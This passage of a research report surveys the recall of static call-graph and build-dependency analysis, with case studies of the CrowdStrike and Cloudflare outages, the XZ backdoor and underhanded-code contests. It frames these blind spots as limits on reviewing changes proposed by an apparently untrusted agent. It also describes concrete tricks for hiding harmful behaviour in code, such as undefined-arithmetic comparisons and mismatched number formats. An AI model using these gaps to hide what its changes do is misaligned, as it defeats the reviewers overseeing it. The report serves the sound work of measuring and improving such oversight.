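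A user who wrote to Soot's mailing list under the heading *Confused about Soot reflection resolver in Spark* faced the same choice. The conservative option made every class reachable, but without it Soot resolved none of the classes that the program loaded by name. The user wanted Soot to resolve only those classes.

People can also supply the missing information themselves. Reif spent about an hour and a half on Xalan, examining ten reflective calls and adding 17 classes and 50 starting points to OPAL's configuration. OPAL's graph then included 91% of the methods that ran in a trial execution, up from 30%. Reif considers the effort worthwhile for a team that analyzes the same program repeatedly, but a later change may introduce a reflective call that these additions don't cover.

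### How analyzers compare

*Judge* (Reif, Kübler and colleagues, 2019) presents tools for finding out which features an analyzer supports. Their test suite, which Reif's thesis extends, has 122 tiny programs in 23 categories. Each program isolates one feature as far as possible and is marked with the call that a correct graph must contain. Reif ran ten algorithms from four Java frameworks (Soot, WALA, OPAL and Doop) on the suite. The table gives the tests passed by one algorithm from each framework.

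| Feature | Tests | Soot (CHA) | WALA (RTA) | OPAL (RTA) | Doop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls to a class's own version of a method | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Static initializers | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Other calls begun by the virtual machine | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reflection, name given at the call | 9 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Reflection, name given elsewhere | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lambdas and references to methods | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
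| Serialization | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All 23 categories | 122 | 67 | 67 | 102 | 42 |

Soot and WALA have the same overall score but fail different tests. WALA handles every lambda and none of the harder reflection, while Soot does almost the reverse. A team that replaced one with the other would lose some calls and gain others, and the overall score would not show the change.

OPAL's lead deserves some caution because Reif worked with the group that develops it. The number of tests a tool passes may also predict little about how well it handles real programs, since OPAL passed the most tests and still missed nearly all of Xalan.

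Soot's perfect score on the harder reflection tests depends on conservative settings, under which Soot treats every class as one the program might create. Seven other tests involve `Unsafe`, an internal Java interface that can directly replace the object in a field. CHA and RTA pass all seven because they don't track which object a field holds. Soot's more refined algorithms track this but not the changes made through `Unsafe`, so they pass none. In such cases, a more precise algorithm misses real calls as well as removing false ones.

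Reif and colleagues searched several large collections of code for the features in the suite and found that those supported by Java up to version 7 were widely used throughout. Reflection and serialization appeared with moderate frequency in both old and recent code. The researchers conclude that support for the features varies so much between frameworks that comparing their call graphs is "bogus", even when the frameworks nominally use the same algorithm.

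### Settings that change the graph

Zhong and colleagues found a way to look for mistakes without knowing the true call graph. If one algorithm is more precise than another, its graph should contain no edges that the other lacks:

edges(more precise) ⊆ edges(less precise)

They count every exception as a *violation*. A violation means either that the less precise algorithm missed a real call or that the more precise one added a false call, and each case needs a closer look to tell which. They applied the same test to settings that are supposed to increase precision, using more than 125 small Java programs and recent versions of Soot, SootUp (Soot's successor), WALA and Doop.

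One such setting in WALA is *object sensitivity*, which makes the analysis distinguish between objects of the same class by where the program created them. This should only remove false calls, but switching it on produced 516 violations across four algorithms, and the new graphs were on average only 39% similar to the old ones. The graphs changed so much because the setting also affects how WALA handles reflection, which few users would expect. By default, WALA ignores a call to `Class.forName` unless the name is constant. Object sensitivity activates a part of WALA that estimates which classes the name could refer to, which recovers some real calls and adds some false ones.

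The effect of a setting also depends on the algorithm. *Field sensitivity* tracks each of an object's fields separately. In WALA, it revealed one missing call under RTA, which had lost an object inside a list under the default settings, and none under the other three algorithms. With object sensitivity, some algorithms follow the guessed calls to methods they would not otherwise have reached.

Zhong and colleagues also report that changing the algorithm and the settings together sometimes causes more violations than the two changes cause separately. This is doubtful, because if the algorithm is changed first and then the settings, any edge in the final graph that wasn't in the original must have appeared at one of those steps. The combined count therefore can't exceed the sum of the two. Yet for one pair of WALA's algorithms, they report no violations when only the algorithm changes, none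 when only field sensitivity changes, and eight when both do. Variation between runs or a counting error seems more likely than a real effect. The figures for Soot have a similar problem, since they vary with settings that supposedly leave its graphs unchanged. The individual cases that the researchers traced to a cause are better evidence that settings and algorithms affect each other.

The differences between frameworks were even larger. Graphs from Soot and WALA, both using RTA, were about 21% similar. For three of the lambda programs, the SootUp and WALA graphs had no edge in common. Static initializers accounted for about 45% of all violations, lambdas and related calls for 30%, and reflection for 15%. Static initializers scored well in Reif's tests, which checked whether a graph contained particular calls. They account for so many violations here because Zhong and colleagues counted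 every difference, and Soot includes initializers by default that WALA often omits.

Some of the disagreement only reflects a difference in scope. Doop's graphs had about 15,000 edges, while Soot's and WALA's had about 150, because Doop also includes calls inside native code and Java's own runtime. Similarity is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two graphs. Even if Doop's graph contained all 150 of Soot's edges, the score would be 150/15,000, or 1%. The test programs are also artificial, each written around one feature, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary software.

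In all these comparisons, the analyzers finished normally and produced plausible graphs. Rafieian and colleagues point out that a tool typically gives no warning when it skips a construct, and that its documentation offers general statistics at most. Eleven years after the manifesto asked for omissions to be stated openly, users still can't tell from the output whether a tool skipped anything in a particular program. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, which adds warnings about skipped constructs to existing analyzers. Even a tool's maintainers may need to investigate before they know whether a missing call is a mistake. When Rafieian and colleagues reported gaps in the handling of errors that Java raises automatically, Soot's maintainers fixed theirs, while WALA's said theirs was a deliberate tradeoff that should be documented more clearly.

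## How much do analyzers miss in ordinary programs?

Researchers usually measure what a static call graph misses by running the program and counting the recorded calls that the graph lacks. Some studies instead count the functions that ran but have no path in the graph from the program's starting points.

Nobody wrote the programs in these studies to mislead an analyzer, so the results are averages over ordinary code. They don't measure how much a tool would miss if an author tried to hide something from it.

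### How far to trust a recording

Helm and colleagues explained in 2024 that such measurements can mislead in two ways. First, the runs may not start where the graph starts. Many researchers run a project's unit tests, and a unit test can call a function that the finished program never uses. A static graph that starts at the program's main function correctly omits that function, but the comparison counts it as missing. In the worst case, an excellent graph could score close to 0%.

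The runs may also cover too little of the program. Suppose R is the measured recall and c is the share of the true call graph that the runs covered. If the runs and the graph start from the same place, then:

R × c ≤ true recall ≤ 1 − (1 − R) × c

The lower limit is the recall if the graph misses every call that the runs didn't cover, and the upper limit is the recall if it misses none of them. If measured recall is 90% and the runs cover half of the true graph, true recall could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. If they cover 90% of the true graph, the range narrows to between 81% and 91%. Nobody knows the covered share, c, exactly, but adding runs that reach new code raises it and tightens both limits.

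Helm and colleagues did this for four Java programs. They started the runs and the static graphs from the same method and fed the programs large public collections of files. They then wrote more inputs by hand for code that had not run, and used a *fuzzer*, a tool that randomly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new code. For Axion, a database, the fuzzer raised the share of branches covered from 51% to 58%. Coverage of the four programs ranged from 12% to 65%, partly because much of their code cannot run from the chosen starting method.

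OPAL's class hierarchy analysis found 92% to 95% of the recorded calls in each program. Its graphs had 3.4 to 5 million edges, fewer than 1% of which appeared in the recorded runs. Algorithms that track which objects a variable can hold produced much smaller graphs, but they found between 30% and 91% of the recorded calls, depending on the program and the framework.

The results also differed between methods and calls. For Batik, which converts drawings to images, one of Doop's graphs contained 65% of the methods that ran but only 30% of the calls. A method appears in the graph as long as the tool finds one route to it, even if the tool misses every other caller. A backward walk from an edit needs those other callers, so the 30% figure is more relevant to impact estimates.

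For Xerces, a library that reads XML files, four of the eight graphs contained at least 99% of the library's own methods that ran. The other four contained none, because the tools that built them could not follow one use of reflection at the start of the program. The eight graphs average about 50%, but none of them scored near that.

### Java programs

The best-known Java figures come from Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*. They ran 31 programs with both the projects' own tests and automatically generated ones, then checked how many of the methods that ran appeared in call graphs built by Doop. The median recall was 88.4%. It was 85.9% with only the projects' own tests and 90.4% with only the generated ones, probably because developers' tests exercise more of the features that are hard to analyze.

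With Doop's best support for reflection and similar features, the median rose to 93.5%, but the analysis did not finish within six hours for 11 of the 31 programs.

Reflective calls accounted for fewer than 10% of the missed methods. The main causes were objects that came from native code and calls started by the Java virtual machine itself. About four fifths of the missed methods were in Java's own libraries, which a team using Java doesn't edit, so the gap may be smaller for the team's own code than the median suggests. But a path between two parts of an application can pass through those libraries, so a missing edge there can still hide the effect of an edit.

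In the newest Java measurement, published in November 2026, Rafieian and colleagues report the number of missed calls but not recall. On the same 25 real programs, WALA missed 223 calls, OPAL 448 and Soot 548, even with every option for including more calls switched on. The researchers left out calls from Java's own libraries and calls started by the virtual machine, which include one of the largest groups in the 2020 study. They also counted a missed call only if the calling method was in the static graph, so when a tool missed a whole region of a program, they counted only the calls into that region.

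Rafieian and colleagues grouped most of the missed calls by the pattern that caused them. For each tool, the three most common patterns accounted for almost half of the grouped calls. An analyzer might therefore miss far more calls in a program that relies on those patterns than in one that avoids them.

### Android apps

The figures for Android are much worse. Samhi and colleagues reported in 2024 that 13 static tools missed an average of 61% of the methods that ran. The tools that used class hierarchy analysis missed the fewest, about 40% in the best case. SootFX missed nearly everything because it looked for the start of an app in the wrong place. FlowDroid, which looks for leaks of private data, missed an average of 1,294 methods per app with class hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with its most precise algorithm.

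Android or another framework, rather than the app's own code, called 20% of the missed methods. Those methods called the other 80%, directly or indirectly.

The 61% needs several qualifications. Samhi and colleagues began with 1,000 apps but compared the tools only on the 126 that every tool could analyze, which were probably among the simplest. Seven of the tools read only an app's main code file and ignore any others, so some of the gap is not due to difficult language features. The developers of five tools answered the researchers' questions. None was surprised by the results, and they said they had not aimed for a complete call graph.

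The researchers also tested each app for only five minutes, using random taps and other input, which on average ran only 8% of its methods. They argue that their result therefore understates the problem. That is true of the number of missed methods, which further runs can only increase, but the percentage could fall if the code that never ran is easier to analyze than the code that did.

### Python and JavaScript

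PyCG is a widely studied tool that builds call graphs for Python. Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *PyCG*, tested it on 112 tiny programs, each written around one feature, and it found every call in 103 of them (92%). On five real packages, it found an average of only 70% of the calls, although 99% of the calls it reported were correct. Two older tools found an average of 21% and 14% of the calls in the same packages.

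Two later studies measured PyCG on other software. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used six applications and identified the true calls by running tests and inspecting the code. *DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) recorded the calls made during the test suites of 39 projects.

| Year | Software | What the graph should contain | PyCG's recall |
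|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 packages | Calls in graphs that a researcher drew by hand | 70% |
| 2023 | 6 applications | Calls within the application | 76% |
| 2023 | The same 6 | Chains of calls from the starting functions | 61% |
| 2023 | The same 6, with the packages they use | Chains of calls from the starting functions | 48% |
| 2024 | 39 projects | Calls recorded during tests | 49% |

PyCG's recall for a team's own code is probably well above the 49% measured in the 2024 study, though Bouzenia and colleagues don't give a separate figure. Of the called functions that PyCG missed, 59% were built into Python, such as the one that trims spaces from text, and a team doesn't edit those. About another 12% of the mismatches arose only because the two tools gave the same function different names.

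The drop in recall from 76% for calls to 61% for whole chains of calls is more informative for impact estimates. Both figures describe the same applications, but an error early in a chain also affects the score for everything after it. For two of the six applications, recall fell from about 60% to just over 30%. For another, it rose from 87% to 90%, presumably because the missing calls were not on important routes. Huang and colleagues' own tool did somewhat better, with recall of 82% for calls and 66% for chains.

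Researchers still use the small tests. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports that a new Python analyzer of the same name found every call in 103 of the 112 programs, matching PyCG's score from five years earlier. Because PyCG's results fell so far on real packages, this score is a poor guide to how much either tool would miss in a large application.

The hand-drawn graphs behind the 2021 figure also left calls out, even though a researcher spent an average of ten hours on each. When Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran one of the packages in 2026, they recorded 87 direct calls between functions that appear in its graph, but the graph was missing 21 of those calls. Whether PyCG found such calls did not affect its score, so the 70% could be too high or too low.

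There are fewer figures for JavaScript. Salis and colleagues cite a 2013 tool for code editors that found at least 85% of the calls recorded in test runs. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a 2022 result for SōjiTantei, a tool that looks for routes from JavaScript projects to security flaws in the packages they use. It missed 48% of the routes that people had found by hand. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one counts single calls and the other counts complete routes.

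### When a few missing calls hide most of a program

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also provide the clearest recent example of how much code a few missing call-graph edges can hide. In October 2026 they reported on two Python programs, asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which lists a website's subdomains. They built the call graphs with Joern and followed the calls from each program's starting points to see which functions were reachable in the graph.

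In asciinema, the graph reached 11 of 134 functions. The project's own test script ran 86 of the other 123, and further runs that the researchers designed raised that total to 113. The graph therefore reached 11 of the 124 functions that ran, or 9%. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions that the graph could not reach did run, and the graph reached 51 of the 70 functions that ran, or 73%.

Joern missed functions in asciinema mostly because of how the program's command line works. A user types a command such as "play" or "record", and the program stores the matching class as a value and runs it later. Joern missed that step, so it also missed the commands and most of what they call. Adding three missing edges to the graph made 27 of the 113 missed functions reachable. A fourth edge, for a function stored as a parameter's default value, made another 23 reachable. Recovering all 113 took 50 edges,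 most of which restored only one function each.

A security scanner had found six possible weaknesses in the two programs. Joern's graph showed five of them as unreachable, but all five were in functions that ran. A team using the graph to decide which warnings to read would have ignored them.

The researchers chose these two programs because Joern's graphs disagreed with the hand-drawn ones, so large errors were more likely than in typical programs. In a third program, all 23 functions that Joern marked unreachable were also unreachable in the hand-drawn graph, though nobody ran that program to check. The first two cases show how badly a graph can fail on code that wasn't written to deceive the analyzer, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

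The same gaps would cause an impact estimate to miss affected code. If someone edited asciinema's recording function, a backward walk from it would stop at the missing default value and never reach the command that starts a recording.

### Tests that a tool wrongly skips

None of these studies measured the recall of impact estimates. Apart from the experiment in which Musco and colleagues altered programs and checked which tests failed, the closest evidence comes from research on *regression test selection*. A selection tool works out which tests a change can affect and skips the rest. If it skips a test the change affects, it has missed part of the change's reach.

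*An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution* (Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues, 2016) compared static test selection with Ekstazi, a tool that records what each test uses when it runs, on 985 revisions of 22 open-source Java projects. A static tool that followed dependencies between classes saved about as much time as Ekstazi, but it sometimes skipped tests that Ekstazi selected. A tool that worked with individual methods performed poorly, even though its graph was more detailed.

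Shi, Hadzi-Tanovic and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Reflection-Aware Static Regression Test Selection*. Reflection was the only cause of wrongly skipped tests that the earlier study had observed, so they tested five methods of accounting for it on 1,173 versions of 24 Java projects. Without these methods, selecting and running tests took 69% as long as running every test. The purely static methods skipped no affected tests in the experiments, but even the fastest took 86% as long, which reduced the time saved from 31% to 14%.

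Two other remedies combined static analysis with information from earlier runs. One took 91% of the full time and the other took 76%, but the faster one could still skip an affected test if a test's result depended on which tests had run before it.

Reflection explained every wrongly skipped test in one line of research but few of the missed methods in the study by Sui and colleagues. The two measured different things. Most of the methods that Doop missed were inside Java's own libraries, which the projects' developers don't change. Test selection concerns code that the developers do change, and it follows dependencies between whole classes, so it can miss many individual calls and still choose the right tests. Sui and colleagues also counted calls made through reflection separately from objects created through it, and those objects accounted for more of the missed methods.

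The faster selection method is reasonable for a team that only wants to speed up testing, since an occasional run of the full test suite can catch what it skipped. But a change accepted without human review may never get that second check.

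## What reach comes through configuration and build scripts?

A program's behaviour depends partly on files outside its source code. A configuration file can name the class that handles a request, and a build script can generate code that isn't in the repository. A tool that reads only source code misses dependencies that pass through these files, even if it handles reflection and lambdas well.

Suppose the online shop can calculate delivery charges with either of two classes, `FlatRate` or `ByWeight`. Its configuration file contains the line `shipping = FlatRate`, and at checkout the program reads that line and runs the class it names. This is called *config-driven dispatch*. A backward walk from an edit to `FlatRate` may miss the checkout, just as the walk from `format_price` missed the invoice plugin.

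If someone instead changes the configuration line to `ByWeight`, the walk has no starting point because no function was edited. An estimate based only on the call graph would be empty, even though the change affects the price of every order.

A *feature flag* is a switch, often stored outside the code, that turns part of a program on or off. The source usually contains ordinary calls to both the old and new versions, so the call graph includes both. But turning on the flag may send every customer through code that nobody has used before. Vercel's classifier is meant to label switched-off features as low risk. That is reasonable when the code is merged, but somebody may later turn the feature on from a settings page without a pull request.

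### Frameworks that connect components

Large business applications in Java rely heavily on frameworks, and the most popular is Spring. Spring often creates an application's objects and connects them, a technique called *dependency injection*. It reads which objects to connect from configuration files or from *annotations*, labels that programmers attach to code.

*Jasmine* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a class called `UserController` has a field for a user service but never sets it. Because of an annotation on the field, Spring fills it with a `UserServiceImpl` object when the program runs. A standard analyzer treats the field as empty, so it misses the controller's call to the service's `info` method and marks `info` as unreachable.

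In *Static analysis of Java enterprise applications*, Antoniadis, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2020) measured how much of eight such applications static analyzers cover. The analyzer Doop, starting from the entry points it recognised, reached an average of 14.48% of each application's methods. It reached about 1.8% of alfresco, a document management system with more than 9,000 classes of its own, and none of pybbs, a platform for building websites. A tool that used Doop's call graph of pybbs would find no callers for any edited method. Soot, another analyzer, covered nothing in these applications unless someone listed the entry points by hand.

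The researchers then built JackEE, which adds a model of the frameworks to Doop. It reads annotations and XML configuration files alongside the program and applies rules to them. One rule treats classes with Spring's `@Controller` annotation as entry points, since Spring calls them when a request arrives. Another looks for XML that assigns an object to a field and records that the field can hold that object. Rules written once for a framework work for every application that uses it.

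With this model, average coverage rose to 58.04%, and no application fell below 43.48%. The remaining 42% overstates what the analysis missed, because the researchers counted every method in the application, including any that never run. Doop reached only 42.89% of the methods in a standard set of desktop programs, even with help from recorded reflective calls. The large improvement is therefore more informative than the final percentage. If anything, the comparison favours Doop, because the researchers ran it in its least precise configuration, which tends to include more methods.

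This kind of analysis can be slow. JackEE's most precise version took about two hours on alfresco and 28 hours on dotCMS, another content management system. A less precise version took 41 minutes on alfresco and about two hours on dotCMS. A team could run either version occasionally, but probably not on every proposed change. A company with its own private framework would also have to write rules for it.

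Spring can also add behaviour to a method without changing the method's code. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a logging class contains a text expression that identifies the method `info` as its target. Whenever another object calls `info` through Spring, the logging code runs too. The source of `info` contains no reference to logging, and editing the expression could attach the logging code to different methods. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier tools, including JackEE, didn't model this properly. Their tool, Jasmine, translates Spring's behaviour into ordinary calls that Soot and Doop can analyze. With Jasmine, FlowDroid found twelve paths through which three real programs could leak users' information.

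### Two small changes with large effects

In July 2024 and November 2025, two companies caused major outages by changing data or settings instead of program code. The outages show how far a change can reach through connections that a call graph doesn't contain. They aren't evidence of how well static analysis tools estimate reach, because neither company's account mentions an attempt to use them for that.

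CrowdStrike updates its Falcon security software in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New code goes through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everybody else. Customers can also stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules change more often, and CrowdStrike sent them out without this gradual release. The review describes a file of these rules as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

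On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two new sets of rules for its Falcon software on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of rule was defined with 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon had never needed to read it. One of the new sets required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read the missing input, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

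CrowdStrike had checked the new rules with a validator, but the validator was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. It took ten days for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online.

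Customers had received the faulty code in February, and four earlier sets of rules had worked with it. A reviewer might have noticed in the February code that the numbers didn't match, but would have seen the July update as two more sets of rules in a format that had worked for months.

Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for other companies' websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. Database users already had indirect access to certain tables, and the change made this access explicit, which also let them see the tables' descriptions.

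A program used those descriptions to produce a file for Cloudflare's bot detector. Its query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database. After the change, the query also returned columns from a second database, and the file filled with duplicates.

Cloudflare's servers normally used about 60 *features*, the traits that the detector uses to tell people from bots, and reserved memory for up to 200. The new file had more than 200, which crashed the traffic-handling software. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although by its own figures the number of features seems to have more than tripled.

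Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes from a database it was updating one part at a time, so good and bad versions alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The team first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. Most core traffic was flowing again about three hours after the failures began, and all systems were normal by 17:06, six hours after the permissions change.

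Some customers were on Cloudflare's older traffic software, which didn't crash but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have blocked many real people. A check for crashes alone would have missed this part of the change's reach.

CrowdStrike's change put one unusual requirement in one field, while Cloudflare's adjusted the permissions for tables that people could already use. Neither edit altered the code that crashed, but the new data exposed a limit or mistake that had been there for some time. Both cases are famous because they went so badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often such changes cause harm.

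A tool could cover these dependencies by linking every data file to the whole program that reads it, but then every routine update to CrowdStrike's rules would get the same large estimate of reach. Assuming that a dynamic call may reach any function has the same drawback. CrowdStrike's remedies included releasing rules in stages, checking the number of inputs, and giving customers more control over when updates arrive. Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Meta's lists of forbidden file names send some configuration changes to a person, also without calculating their reach.

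### What build graphs include

A build-target graph can include files that a call graph leaves out. If the shop's build files declare `shipping.conf` as an input to its checkout tests, an edit to that file selects those tests. The graph shows that the edit can affect something, but not which functions read the file.

| What somebody edits | Call graph of the source | Build-target graph |
|---|---|---|
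| A function | Its callers, apart from missed calls | Targets that depend on the function's target |
| Configuration or test data in the repository | Usually nothing | Targets that declare the file as an input |
| The build instructions for a target | Usually nothing | That target and those that depend on it |
| Data that a running program downloads | Nothing | Usually nothing |

The last row covers both outages. Falcon received its rules file after installation, and Cloudflare's file came from a database while the servers were running, so neither file had to be an input when the crashed software was built.

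A build graph also depends on people declaring inputs correctly. Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, compared the files each task opened during a full build with its declared inputs. They found undeclared inputs in 249 of 300 projects built with Make and in 58 of 312 built with the newer Gradle. The problems in Gradle projects often mattered less for the program itself, but they could still cause a tool to skip tests. In the kscript project, for example, the tests relied on an undeclared folder of data files, so editing those files didn't rerun the tests.

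Most of the undeclared inputs in Make projects were *header files*, which C and C++ programs use to share definitions between source files. In the program `qmcalc`, the developers followed the recommended practice of generating lists of the headers that each part needed, but the build script loaded the lists for only two of the three parts. Make would therefore not rebuild the third part after an edit to a header that only that part used.

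These are real mistakes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues proposed fixes to 71 projects, and 45 accepted them, which resolved 235 problems. But the projects were mostly popular ones, and almost half of the selected Gradle projects failed to build without human help, so the percentages may be different for private company software. The percentages also measure the share of projects with at least one mistake, not the share of dependencies missing from the build graph.

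*Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents EChecker, a tool that detects both missing and unnecessary dependencies. In 12 C and C++ projects, it reported 1,635 missing dependencies and 663 unnecessary ones. Sixteen reports of each kind were false alarms.

Three projects accounted for about 87% of the missing dependencies that EChecker reported, and it found none in three others, including the large image-processing library OpenCV. A team therefore can't assume that its build graph has an average number of gaps. Each result also covers only one build configuration. If a program includes extra files when built for another operating system, EChecker would have to check that version separately.

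Some dependencies don't exist until the build begins. For example, a build script may write a header file containing the current version number, which the compiler includes in the program. Lyu and colleagues call these *hidden dependencies*. EChecker combines an analysis of source files and build instructions with a record of the files that the build opens, because the source alone doesn't show these dependencies. Build systems that isolate each task from undeclared files can prevent some dependencies from going undeclared.

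Some package managers also let a package run a script during installation, often for an ordinary purpose such as compiling a component for the user's computer. A graph of package names and versions shows that the application needs the package, but not which files the script creates or changes.

### When the release differs from the repository

Static analysis usually examines the files in a repository, while users often install a separate release. The two can differ for harmless reasons. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) examined the source files distributed with 28 Java packages and found that 23 packages had at least one file that was missing from the repository. An analyzer that read only the repository would have missed some of the code that went into those packages.

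JavaScript releases can have the same gap. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026) found that the published archives of the build tool Vite and one of its plugins contained generated files that were missing from their repository. A signed record linked the Vite release to the version of the source that the researchers had studied. The plugin's record was also valid but pointed to a different version. Even for Vite, the researchers did not rebuild the release to confirm that the source produced the published files.

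In 2024, an attacker exploited such a gap in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and went on to make useful contributions. In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Cox thinks those accounts were probably fake, since many of their addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet.

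Jia Tan had commit access to the repository by the end of 2022 and published a release in March 2023. On 23 February 2024, they hid backdoor code in the project's test data. Binary files were normal there because the project needs unusual compressed files to test its software. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0.

The XZ release archive contained a modified build script that was not in the repository. When some Linux distributions built their packages from the archive, the script put the backdoor into XZ's compression library. An extra script wasn't suspicious in itself. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that developers of C programs commonly prepare release archives on their own computers, with slight changes to the source. It also points out that repeating a build exactly doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive.

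In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin, writing as Larhzu, states that the malicious files in the repository were harmless without the code that activated them, which was never in the repository. Even a perfect analysis of the repository's source code would therefore have examined a different program from the one the distributions built. Jia Tan, the attacker, had also made and signed the archive, so the signature correctly identified its maker.

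The backdoor was meant to give its author control of servers through `sshd`, a program that lets people log in remotely. The original `sshd` doesn't use XZ's library, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to use another library, `libsystemd`, which did. A graph built from the original source of XZ and `sshd` would have had no path between them, while a graph of Debian's finished packages could have shown one. Arch Linux hadn't modified `sshd` this way, so its version was not exposed through `libsystemd`.

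Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after he noticed a program using more processing power than expected. He reported it privately on 28 March and publicly the next day, about five weeks after the release. According to O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source*, Freund said he was not a security researcher, and the compromised version never spread widely. It did reach test versions of Debian and Fedora.

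Cox records an earlier warning, when memory errors in the library began to appear in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix, followed by new versions of the malicious files. Both the memory errors and the slowdown appeared when the software ran. By then, the developers of `libsystemd` had merged a change that would probably have defeated the attack by removing the link to XZ's library. They were only trying to reduce dependencies.

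As a maintainer, Jia Tan could alter and sign a release archive separately from the repository, which the untrusted agent considered here cannot do. The agent might still propose changes to configuration, test data or build scripts, and a call graph of the application's source would usually show no reach for those changes.

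## Does code written to deceive a reader also deceive an analyzer?

The XZ attacker kept the script that activated the backdoor out of the repository. *Underhanded code*, by contrast, is source code that stays in full view and looks innocent to a reader but does something harmful. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) describes a 2003 attempt to add such code to Linux. The attacker typed one equals sign instead of two, which turned a comparison into an instruction to change a value.

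Most other public examples come from contests in which programmers write harmful code and judges decide how innocent it looks. The contestants were trying to fool people, and none of the contests described here scored them on fooling a dependency analyzer. But their entries show where skilled programmers put harmful behaviour when they expect somebody to read the code.

### The contests

Daniel Horn started the Obfuscated V Contest shortly before the 2004 American presidential election. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) wrote that the idea came from scandals over electronic voting and from an older contest for unreadable C programs. Contestants wrote a short program that seemed to count votes for Bush, Kerry and Nader but favoured one of them. The program could miscount every time or only on election day, 2 November.

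The rules in *The Obfuscated V contest* required election-day programs to count correctly on 1 November, so a test run the day before the election would find nothing wrong. Judges read all the programs and ran the one that looked most correct. If it miscounted, it won; otherwise they moved on to the next. Programs earned a bonus if the total number of votes was still right.

Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, was impressed that such a short program could be made to fail on only one day. He founded the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. One year the task was to black out part of an image so that somebody could still recover it, and another year it was to send a piece of luggage to the wrong place. The contest's *FAQ* says that the contest shows the need for more code review and is not an argument against open-source software.

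The 2015 task concerned nuclear disarmament. Inspectors need to check that a warhead is real before a country destroys it, but the country doesn't want to reveal the warhead's design. A program could compare the warhead's radiation with a reference and answer only yes or no. Contestants had to write a comparison that usually worked correctly but accepted a fake under special conditions the country could arrange.

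Under the scoring rules in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016), programs earned more points if they were short and readable, if the fault still looked innocent with syntax highlighting, and if it would pass for an honest mistake when found. Visual tricks, such as a letter that looks like a digit, counted as much as technical ones. Contestants explained the fault in a separate file so that the judges could first read the program without knowing where to look.

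There were more than 40 entries, and about a third relied on undefined arithmetic. For example, dividing zero by zero gives a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another value is false. A program that rejects a warhead only if its score is below a threshold will therefore accept one whose score is undefined. Few of these entries made the short list. Some assumed that the country could tamper with the input directly, some needed contrived conditions, and others divided without first checking for zero, which experienced C programmers tend to notice.

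Linus Åkesson won the Underhanded C Contest with about 60 lines of code. Because of a definition in a header file, two source files used different number formats, and the comparison function misread the measurements it received. A country could remove most of the nuclear material and still pass the inspection. Craver found nothing suspicious in the rest of the code. According to *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, there were no standards at the time for writing or reviewing such software.

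Solidity is a language for *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The Underhanded Solidity Contest took place in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024. The judges receive anonymous entries, and entrants submit the explanation in a separate file, as in Craver (Solidity, 2024). *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024* (Mehta, 2024) lists finding faults in the language's design and testing new features among the contest's aims.

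Wheeler reports that the 2017 contest did lead to improvements. Many entries misled readers by redefining one of Solidity's built-in names. Solidity's developers had begun adding warnings about this shortly before the contest, and they continued afterwards. Other entries exploited the fact that a contract can receive money without running the code that keeps its accounts, which was harder to prevent by changing the language.

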